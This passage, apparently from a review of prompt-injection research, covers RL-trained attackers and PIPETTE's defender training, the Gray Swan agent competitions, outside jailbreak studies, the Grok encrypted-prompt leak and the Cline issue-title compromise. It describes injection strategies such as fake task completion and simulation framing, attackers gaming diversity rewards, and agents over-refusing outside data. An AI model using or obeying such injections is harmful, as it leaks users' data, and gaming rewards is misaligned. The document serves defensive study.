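where *r̄* is the share of attempts that succeed, τ is 0.5 and γ<sub>max</sub> is 5. If 10% of attempts succeed, each success counts 4.2 times as much as usual. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the MetaSecAlign defence, single attempts by PISmith succeeded 87% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks. RL-Hammer managed 48%, and GRPO without either set of changes 5%.

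### A better attacker and a worse defender

He and colleagues ran both red-teamers for 250 steps against two small models with no added defence, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training material was 560 pairs of user task and injected task from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. They saved every injection that worked at any point in a run, then trained the model on them in one of two ways. In imitation training (supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to repeat the actions it took on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the attacked task itself and is rewarded for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

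The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a chat. The others were the TAP and genetic searches, with about 250 attempts per pair. The worst-case ASR is the highest of the three results.

| Model | Red-teamer | Training tasks broken | Injections saved | Worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning | Worst-case ASR after imitation |
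|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

On Qwen, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer. Yet after reinforcement learning, the worst-case attack success rate was 20 points higher against the defender trained on PISmith's attacks than against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also produced the weaker defender in both Llama settings, but it produced the stronger one when Qwen was trained by imitation.

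With 40 pairs, each successful attack moves the ASR by 2.5 points. The large gap on Qwen is eight pairs, or 20 points, and the other three gaps are one or two pairs each, which could easily be chance. Even the eight-pair gap would have a margin of error of about 21 points if the two defenders had been tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same pairs probably narrows that margin, but a second training run might still give a different result. The Llama settings also provide little evidence about whether a higher training ASR means better training data, because the two red-teamers were almost equally successful there. The experiment is therefore one striking counterexample to that idea, but it doesn't show that stronger red-teamers generally produce weaker defenders.

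### One strategy in many wordings

He and colleagues suspect that the red-teamers keep reusing the same strategies for getting the agent to set aside the user's request, such as claiming that the request is already complete. A red-teamer that finds a working strategy can earn the full reward by applying it to one task after another. A developer could then collect thousands of injections that all train the defender to resist the same claim.

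PISmith's bonus for varied wording shrinks to a tenth of its maximum once half the attempts succeed, which is when a developer collecting training data would want it to look for different attacks. This isn't a flaw in a red-teamer built for evaluation, since an attacker needs only one strategy that works. Yin and colleagues designed PISmith for evaluation and left defence training to future work.

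Wen and colleagues observed this repetition in RL-Hammer, which often put the same sentences before and after the attacker's request, whatever the request was. An attacker could copy those sentences and use them without the model. Separate training runs produced different strategies, which suggests that a developer would get more variety from several runs than from one.

The researchers also tried rewarding RL-Hammer for varied injections. With a reward for low word overlap, the overlap score between its injections fell from 0.56 to 0.02 and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. But when the researchers read the injections, they found that RL-Hammer had mostly changed capital letters and phrasing. Another reward used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. RL-Hammer raised that score by putting an irrelevant question in front of the same injection.

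Tava (2026) also found this problem in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, after training a jailbreak attacker and a defender together in three separate runs. By the end, the attacks on each request were only about 62% as spread out, measured by embeddings, as those of the untrained attacker. Meanwhile, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the spread grew by 41% and 66% before falling. The exact figures are less certain because Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results. Tava also did not test whether the narrower attacks produced a weaker defender.

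Controlling token-level randomness does not seem to keep an attacker model's strategies varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied during GRPO, and neither stopped their attacker's strategies from narrowing. OpenAI responded to the same problem differently, by using many defenders to train GPT-Red.

There is some direct evidence that narrow training data leaves gaps in a defence. He, Wang and colleagues described RETA, a forerunner of PIPETTE, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). In a pilot, they trained Qwen3-4B on standard templates and attacks from RL-Hammer, most of which resembled two known templates. The average ASR of five static attacks held out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the five included those two templates. For one of the other three,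 the ASR rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The rise could be chance, but the training failed to help against that attack.

Work on other kinds of model is consistent with this. *PACT* (2026) trains news recommenders to resist articles rewritten to rank higher. When training left out one rewriting strategy, the defence still resisted that strategy better than two alternatives did, but less well than when training included it. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that detectors trained on more varied attacks resisted unfamiliar ones better, though the gains were uneven and couldn't make up for large differences between training and test data.

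### Rewarding a new strategy

Rewards for diversity are older than RL-Hammer. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) used one for indirect prompt injections and kept attacks nearly as varied as those of a model that was only prompted, while noting that diversity is hard to measure. PIPETTE's red-teaming half, PIPETTE-Red, tries to measure it at the level of strategies:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
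2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. An algorithm looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the vectors. This set is the dictionary.
4. A language model gives each basic strategy a name and a description, based on the injections closest to it.

One basic strategy in the dictionary is to pretend that the current task has finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list. A single injection can use both, so assigning each injection to one category would lose information.

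The dictionary comes from solving

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

where the columns of *X* are the vectors for all the descriptions and the columns of *D*, each with a length of at most 1, are 32 basic strategies. Γ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reproduction. The second penalises using many basic strategies at once, so near-duplicate injections end up sharing the same few. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

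To score a new injection *d*, PIPETTE-Red finds the five basic strategies that best reproduce its description. A larger language model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the way *d* works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating is the explainability score, ES. The reward for covering new ground is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=a\,\big(1-\text{ES}(D,d)\big)$$

where *a* is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful injection rated 5 earns no coverage reward, and one rated 2 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing however unusual it is, since otherwise the attacker could collect the reward by writing nonsense. The attacker also keeps its ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight.

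Every 25 steps, PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary with the successful injections that the old one explained poorly. A new strategy therefore earns a high reward only until the next rebuild. Earlier strategies stay in the dictionary, so the attacker can't earn that reward again by going back to them.

He et al. used the same score to check whether the older red-teamers had stopped finding new strategies. They built a dictionary from each red-teamer's successful attacks and measured how well it explained the ChatInject attacks, which none of the red-teamers had trained on. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early steps. PIPETTE-Red's scores reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. These results support the explanation, but they come from one family of attacks and depend on a language model's ratings,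 which nobody has compared with human judgements. An attacker that learned to exploit a word-overlap score might also learn to write injections that distort the language model's ratings.

### Whether variety made the difference

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate (ASR) in all four settings. On Qwen, it was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after imitation training. On Llama, the corresponding rates were 10.0% and 5.0%.

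However, PIPETTE-Red was also the most successful attacker. It broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, and it saved the most injections on both (8,299 and 2,112, respectively). These larger collections may partly explain why training on its attacks produced better defenders. The closest comparison is with PISmith on Qwen, where the two broke nearly the same share of tasks and PIPETTE-Red saved 16% more injections. After reinforcement learning, the worst-case ASR was 20.0% with PIPETTE-Red's injections and 47.5% with PISmith's, a gap that 16% more data seems unlikely to explain.

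The red-teamers also sampled the training tasks differently. PIPETTE-Red attacked 12 task pairs per step and the other two attacked four, so over 250 steps PIPETTE-Red sampled each pair about 5.4 times on average, compared with 1.8 for the others. Training on more tasks could itself lead to more varied attacks.

He et al. ran a fairer test on Qwen3-4B that changed only the coverage reward, using RETA's version of it. They divided each red-teaming run into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's ASR rose from 20% against the first phase's defender to 25% against the last phase's. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend favours the reward, but the two runs' final defenders were only five points apart, and the run with the reward had started much worse.

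There is stronger evidence that discovered attacks make better training data than ready-made templates. In the RETA study, the genetic search broke 57.5% of 40 tasks on the untrained Qwen model, 50.0% after the model was trained on static templates alone, and 17.5% after it was trained on attacks that the red-teamer had found.

### The cost to ordinary work

Training on attacks can make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of 97 AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with no attack present. The untrained Qwen completed 61.86% and the untrained Llama 40.21%.

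| Model | Source of attacks | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | After PIPETTE's full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 49.48% | 54.64% | – |
| | PISmith | 53.61% | 60.82% | – |
| | PIPETTE-Red | 58.76% | 59.79% | 64.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 15.46% | 29.90% | – |
| | PISmith | 16.49% | 25.77% | – |
| | PIPETTE-Red | 29.90% | 35.05% | 41.24% |

Imitation training reduced task completion the most. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15 of the 97 tasks, down from 39. The low ASRs after imitation training may partly reflect this loss of ability, because an agent that can barely finish the user's task may also fail to finish the attacker's. He and colleagues suggest that imitation works badly because it only shows the agent one recorded sequence of actions. If the agent departs from that sequence, for instance by abandoning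 a harmless email that contains a command, the recording doesn't show it how to recover.

Reinforcement learning does react to what the agent chooses, but the basic version gives the whole run a single score:

$$r_{\text{def}}=u\,(1-a)$$

Here *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and *a* is again 1 if the attack succeeds. An agent that halts scores zero, which should discourage needless refusals, but an agent that obeys the attacker also scores zero. Suppose an agent opens an email, correctly ignores the instruction in it, and then gives up on the summary because the email looked suspicious. The zero counts equally against ignoring the instruction and giving up on the summary. If the agent instead obeys the instruction, the zero also counts against opening the email, which the user's task required. Training has to identify the faulty steps from many such scores, and it may make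 the agent cautious about emails in general.

PIPETTE's defensive half uses information that is available only during training, when the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The agent first acts without help. The software then calculates how likely each token of its output would have been under two different notes, one telling the agent to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey:

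$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid H,z^{+},y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j\mid H,z^{-},y_{<j})}$$

The model π gives the probability of token *y<sub>j</sub>*, given the conversation *H* with the injection in it, the earlier tokens *y<sub>&lt;j</sub>*, and either the safe note *z*<sup>+</sup> or the unsafe note *z*<sup>−</sup>. A token that begins a call to forward private messages is more likely with the unsafe note, so its score is negative. A token in the summary the user asked for is more likely with the safe note, so its score is positive. Both notes have the same format, so the comparison mostly cancels any effect of adding a note. Training gives these scores a small weight and combines them with the score for the whole run.

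The agent also learns to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. A judge model rewards it for making them. He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | ChatInject ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
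| Single score only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The single score accounts for most of the fall in ASR. It also raised utility under attack by about 14 points, and the checks added another 11. The token scores mainly improved benign utility, by four tasks out of 97. That difference is too small to be sure of, but full training also beat the single score by six tasks on Llama.

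Reasoning about the user's task can still leave an agent too compliant or too cautious. Among RETA's failures, He and colleagues found agents that correctly called an instruction untrustworthy and then carried it out. Others refused to use any information from outside sources, even when the user's task depended on it, as when a user asks an agent to pay the amount shown on a bill.

### The complete method under repeated attack

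He et al. tested the complete PIPETTE method on three models, using the TAP and genetic searches and the same 40 AgentDojo pairs. On the largest model, they compared PIPETTE with SecOPD, which trains an agent to act as it would if the injection weren't there.

| Model | Defence | TAP ASR | Genetic ASR | Utility under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
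| | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

PIPETTE's attack success rates range from 0% to 10%. The results on the two larger models are the most informative because the same searches often succeeded before training. On GPT-OSS-20B, the genetic search broke 37 of the 40 pairs before training and four after. The 0% on Llama is less impressive because TAP had broken only three pairs before training.

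PIPETTE's training barely reduced the larger models' performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.81% of the clean tasks before the training and 92.78% after it, while the SecOPD version completed 84.54%. Under attack, PIPETTE's version finished slightly fewer user tasks than SecOPD's but followed the attacker's instructions much less often.

These attackers were weak in two respects. Their injections were written by a 4-billion-parameter model, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The searches also used their standard prompts, which did not mention PIPETTE, so the attackers could adapt only to the agent's behaviour. Knowing how the defence worked had helped the attacker against MELON. An attacker who knew that PIPETTE's agent checks each tool call against the user's request could try to make the injected task look like part of that request.

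The range of tasks was also limited. The repeated searches ran only on AgentDojo. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, He and colleagues ran only static attacks, which averaged an ASR below 2% on each of the four models they trained. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so although its tasks were new, the agents had trained with some of the same email, calendar, banking and file tools, and some of the attackers' goals were similar.

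PIPETTE also goes through the cycle only once. The red-teamer attacks the original model and the defender trains on the results, but nobody trains a new red-teamer against the finished defender, which may have weaknesses the original lacked. He et al. warn that a new red-teamer might succeed too rarely to learn anything. RL-Hammer and PISmith were built to solve this problem, so a second round might need their techniques as well as the reward for new strategies.

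## Checks by people and outside testers

A developer that tests its own model usually chooses the attacker, the scenarios and the judge, and any of the three may already have shaped the model's training. GPT-Red, for example, wrote attacks for both training and testing GPT-5.6. Scenarios can overlap too, because a team that never thought of a certain use for its agent will leave it out of both the training and test tasks. An overlap in judges is harder to notice. If the same judge model gives the rewards in training and the scores in testing, the target model may learn to write harmful answers that the judge wrongly passes, which would lower the attack success rate (ASR) without making the target safer.

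An outside check is useful to the extent that it changes the benchmark, the judge, or both. An evaluator who reruns the developer's benchmark with the developer's judge may catch an arithmetic mistake, but will still overlook any problems that the benchmark and judge miss.

### Two public competitions

The largest outside checks on agents have been public competitions hosted by Gray Swan, a security company that also runs several of Anthropic's tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked the models both as users and through third-party content, and they succeeded against every model in every scenario.

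*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, held in late 2025, that covered only indirect injections. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply, which is often all a user reads. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its inbox summary. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

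| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The drop in published success rates between the two competitions partly reflects a change in how they were calculated. Zou and colleagues divided successes in the first competition by user sessions, which could contain several attempts, and reported rates of 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes in the second by attempts, and reported rates of 0.5% to 8.5% for individual models. Dividing by attempts in both cases gives overall rates of 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second. These similar rates don't show a lack of progress, because the first includes direct attacks, the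 second competition required concealment, and the models and scenarios were different.

Comparisons within the second competition are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 0.5%. Two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%.

About 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, and many of those attempts were rough drafts. Participants still broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, with an average of about 320 attempts per scenario. For an attacker who can practise on their own account, the 13 scenarios matter more than the 0.5%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios. They also made more attempts against it (19,600), which may explain a few of the extra scenarios but not a per-attempt success rate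 17 times as high.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. Dziemian and colleagues compared the ASR of 13 models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They found a weak negative correlation (*r* = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a stronger relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but one had almost twice the ASR of the other. Zou and colleagues had also found little connection in 2025. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o, for example, but not correspondingly harder to attack. The developer's training methods seem to affect robustness more than general ability does.

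### How far the attacks carried over

After the second competition, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one once against all 13 models and two others. An attack's success rate depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Jain found a similar one-way pattern between GPT-5.4 and Gemini in the replay experiment described earlier.

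An outside tester with a limited budget should search for attacks on the most robust model available, since attacks that work on it will probably work on less robust models too. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, partly because most of them were found using less robust models.

Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally broken, although for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. Because results vary this much between trials, one failed replay is weak evidence that a developer has fixed a vulnerability.

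### How independent the competitions were

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the first competition. Anthropic proposed the second and made suggestions about its design and the paper, and an Anthropic model then finished first. Gray Swan gave the models random names that differed for each participant, so people couldn't deliberately go easy on one company. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the choice of scenarios favoured anyone. UK and US government institutes also gave feedback on the scenarios and scoring.

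Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but once a developer has the attacks, they are no longer an outside test of its next model. For example, GPT-5.6 got a perfect score on replayed attacks from this competition. Wallace and colleagues say those attacks were held out of training, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

Fresh attacks avoid this problem. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, recommends collecting them through competitions. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and newer models.

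### An outside study of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Franco tested how easily automated attacks could jailbreak two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (Franco, 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*). Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and has no affiliation with Anthropic. But the lab develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks, so it has some interest in showing that the tool finds failures.

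The study used four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Two of the families were the iterative searches TAP and PAIR. The third was a single attempt to justify the request with a persuasive story. The fourth applied six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it up. The attacker was an uncensored open model with only black-box access.

A fast scorer flagged possible successes during the attack. Three other models then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak if at least two rated it harmful. A later revision replaced the three models with five judges from five companies and required four to agree. The table lists the attack success rates from both versions.

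| Attack | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% |
| PAIR | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% |
| One persuasive attempt | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

In the June version, TAP and PAIR produced 1,248 of the 1,620 confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 (77%) and 639 of the 702 on Fable 5 (91%). Franco gives higher shares, 95% and 97%, by including the persuasive attempts, which, unlike TAP and PAIR, don't react to the target's replies. The share from TAP and PAIR would probably be higher if PAIR had covered all the requests, but it covered only about half because a software error stopped the campaign against Fable 5 partway through.

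The fixed disguises failed despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. TAP succeeded on 5–12% of requests with a search only three steps deep, and 247 of its 477 successes on Fable 5 came at the first step. Franco concludes that further steps help the attacker little, but a three-step search can't show what a hundred steps would achieve.

### What an outside score still depends on

An outside tester's judge can be as fallible as a developer's. One of the three original judges had agreed with the fast scorer on 99–100% of flagged answers, so a single vote from either of the other two effectively decided the result. With the new panel, TAP's ASR on child-safety requests to Opus 4.8 fell from 27.6% to 18.6%. For TAP and the persuasive attempts combined, Franco's revision gives Opus 4.8 an ASR of 10.39% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. Fable 5 had the lower ASR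 under every rule, so the ranking of the two models is much more certain than either model's percentage.

Fable 5 also often returned an empty response, answering only 56% of these attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that got an answer, the attack success rate was almost the same for both models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An empty response still stops an attacker, so Fable 5 was harder to exploit in this test. But the study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 also returns empty responses to ordinary users.

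The revision adds a newer model, Fable 5.1. Its attack success rate (ASR) for the same two kinds of attack was 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Most of the difference from Fable 5 came from single persuasive attempts, whose ASR rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. If the comparison is fair, developers and customers can't assume that the newest version is the safest.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may not be entirely fair, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker writes more persuasively, that could explain part of the rise. It is less likely to explain all of it, because TAP's attack success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% with the newer attacker. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size, and notes that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the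 question.

The models also had different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 produced phishing or ransomware material in 26.7% of attempts, while the rate for both Fable models was at or near zero. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. A company choosing a model would learn more from the category closest to its own use than from the average.

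*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) is a second outside comparison of the same models. Hall's company, 0DIN, runs a bug-bounty programme for jailbreaks, so it has a commercial interest. It replayed jailbreaks it already knew and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The number fell by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, whereas the ASR of Franco's TAP search fell by only 47%. The measures differ, but one would expect this gap if developers fix known attacks faster than they improve resistance to new ones. Hall calls the 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

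### What people and automated attackers each find

People are still good at inventing an attack method and spotting where else it might work. In the late-2025 competition, one participant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In the contest run by Nasr's team, people also broke tasks that the automated search had failed to break.

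GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than the competition's participants when it attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. But the participants' average includes beginners and rough drafts, so it is a poor guide to how well the best participants did. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

Automated attackers are better than people at coverage and repetition. They can work through 7,826 requests with the same effort on each, then do it again for the next model, which no team of people could do. In a competition, participants choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people account for a large share of the successful attacks, so attack success rates depend on who takes part.

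An automated attacker normally works inside a scenario that somebody has given it. It can try thousands of wordings for the body of one email, but it won't usually test whether an attacker could put text somewhere else, or what the agent's passwords would open. People who examine a whole product can find such problems even if they use only known attack text.

Outside evaluators have a fresh view of a model but often poor access to it. Franco could see only the model's text output, and 0DIN lost its access altogether. A developer can also see the model's reasoning, its probabilities and each filter's decisions. Outsiders are therefore likely to miss weaknesses that take a long or well-informed search to find, while the developer is more likely to miss weaknesses that its own assumptions lead it to overlook.

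### From a tested model to a deployed system

Most of these tests measure a model on its own. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off any filters that normally ran with their models, but the risk to a user depends on the whole system. For one hostile text, the chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(R)\;P(O\mid R)\;P(A\mid R,O)\;P(U\mid R,O,A)$$

where *R* means that the text reaches the model, *O* that the model obeys it, *A* that the agent's permissions allow the harmful action, and *U* that nobody stops or reverses the action in time. A model's ASR is an estimate of the second factor only, under the conditions of the test.

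The other factors can make a deployed system much safer than the model alone. A filter may remove the text before the model reads it, and an agent without permission to send email can't forward anything. Monitoring can stop an action or close the attacker's account. Safeguards made a large difference in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6. The competition also gave attackers more information than they normally have, since they could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.

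Deployment can also raise the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in an issue brief on agent security that public-facing agents are more exposed to untrusted inputs. A customer may connect a model to tools the developer never tested, or give it text from strangers in a form the tests didn't include. The second factor can then be far higher than the published ASR, and the third may be close to 1.

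Researchers keep finding such weaknesses in products on the market. In *AI agent security* (2026), Constantin reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was among the targets. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's Grok that could steal a user's chats and other personal information. The attacker puts encrypted instructions on a web page, and Grok decrypts them while summarising the page. A filter that scans the page beforehand detects only meaningless text. Grok was still leaking data in August, although xAI had known of the weakness since June.

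Encoded requests almost never worked in Franco's study, but it tested models other than Grok, and it tested jailbreaks, which the target only had to refuse. The Grok attack used the product's ability to decode text and open web addresses on a user's behalf, so a low attack success rate (ASR) for encoded jailbreaks would have been little warning of it.

### The Cline incident

As far as the reports show, these demonstrations had no real victims, but an incident at Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, did affect users. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher adnanthekhan, explains how the incident became possible. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort issues, the problem reports that people submit on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands, and its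 instructions included the title that person had given the issue.

An attacker could use the title to make the agent install a software package that ran the attacker's code. The rest of the attack relied on ordinary security flaws. The agent shared a store of saved files with the process that built Cline's nightly test releases, so the attacker could plant files there and wait for that process to load them. The process held publishing credentials that also worked for Cline's main releases.

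The researcher reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted on February 9, after the researcher had published the details, but deleted the wrong credential. On February 17, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. Cline found no malicious code, and its editor extensions were not affected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

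The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" came in through the issue-sorting agent, but this isn't certain. Release logs from late January and early February contain signs of planted files, and adnanthekhan considers the agent the most obvious way in. The researcher confirmed the weakness itself by reproducing it on a copy of the project.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which executed the planted code every time in the researcher's tests on the copied project. Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the late-2025 competition. That competition involved outside attackers and included coding agents, but it was not Anthropic's own pre-release test.

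The most likely explanation is where the attacker's text appeared. In the competition, it arrived in outside content, such as a file or a tool's output, which developers train models to give no authority. Cline's set-up pasted the title into the agent's instructions, so the model received a stranger's words as part of its operator's request. Installing a package is also a normal step for a coding agent, and Opus 4.5 could not inspect the code before it ran.

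The competition's results gave at most a general warning. Opus 4.5 had failed in 13 of 37 scenarios when people kept trying, which is a good reason not to let strangers' text direct an agent that can run commands. But no ASR for the model could have revealed the shared files or the overpowered credentials. Aikido Security, another company, had already published research on the same kind of misconfiguration. A test of the whole set-up exposed the problem in Cline's case. The researcher copied the project, opened an issue with a hostile title and watched what the agent did.

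## Fixing single weaknesses or changing how models are built and tested

A developer who finds a working attack has to decide how much to change. If the attack is an email that gets an assistant to forward private messages when the user only wanted a summary of the inbox, the developer can respond in three ways:

- **Instance fix.** The developer blocks this email and close copies of it, for example by adding a pattern to the mail filter or by training the filter on a thousand rewordings. An attacker who wraps the same request in a different story may still get through.
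- **Process-level defence.** The developer trains the model on this email along with many other attacks, then searches for attacks that work on the new model and trains again. The aim is a model that ignores instructions in emails generally, including emails nobody has written yet.
- **System design.** The developer assumes that some email will eventually fool the model, and arranges the software so that an assistant working on a summary cannot send messages. A fooled model can then write a bad summary but can't leak anything.

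Instance fixes and process-level defences can each change either a filter or the model itself. *DARWIN* (2026), for example, describes a filter that trains continuously on attacks from an evolving attacker. This is a process-level defence because the developer keeps searching for attacks on the repaired version.

### The case for instance fixes

The best argument for fixing single weaknesses is speed. Suppose attackers send the malicious email to 1,000 inboxes an hour and it works on half of them. The attack will have 10,000 victims if a fix takes 20 hours, and about 500,000 if stopping it takes a new model version that is six weeks away. The new model will also resist other attacks, but that does little for people attacked during those six weeks.

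*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer can defend against jailbreaks with very few examples. The defender received one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used this material in five kinds of defence for three models that are now old, including GPT-4o.

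The best defence was a small input filter retrained on the imitations. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary requests as before. Without the imitations, the average ASR across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Text patterns written by a language model also worked well on familiar attacks, but their effectiveness dropped much more than the filter's on the variants.

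The "unfamiliar" attacks were similar to the familiar ones. For the strategy that hides a request in a cipher, the defender saw a Caesar cipher or character codes, and the test used Morse code. The 93.6% figure therefore shows that a fix can cover variations on a known strategy, but it is little evidence of how a fix would handle a new one. Peng and colleagues also didn't test the defence against attackers who knew how it worked, and they warn that such attackers might design attacks to get around it.

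They add that rapid fixes suit attacks that do little harm each time they succeed, because the developer has time to notice and respond. A fix can't retrieve messages that the assistant has already sent, though it can protect other inboxes from the malicious email.

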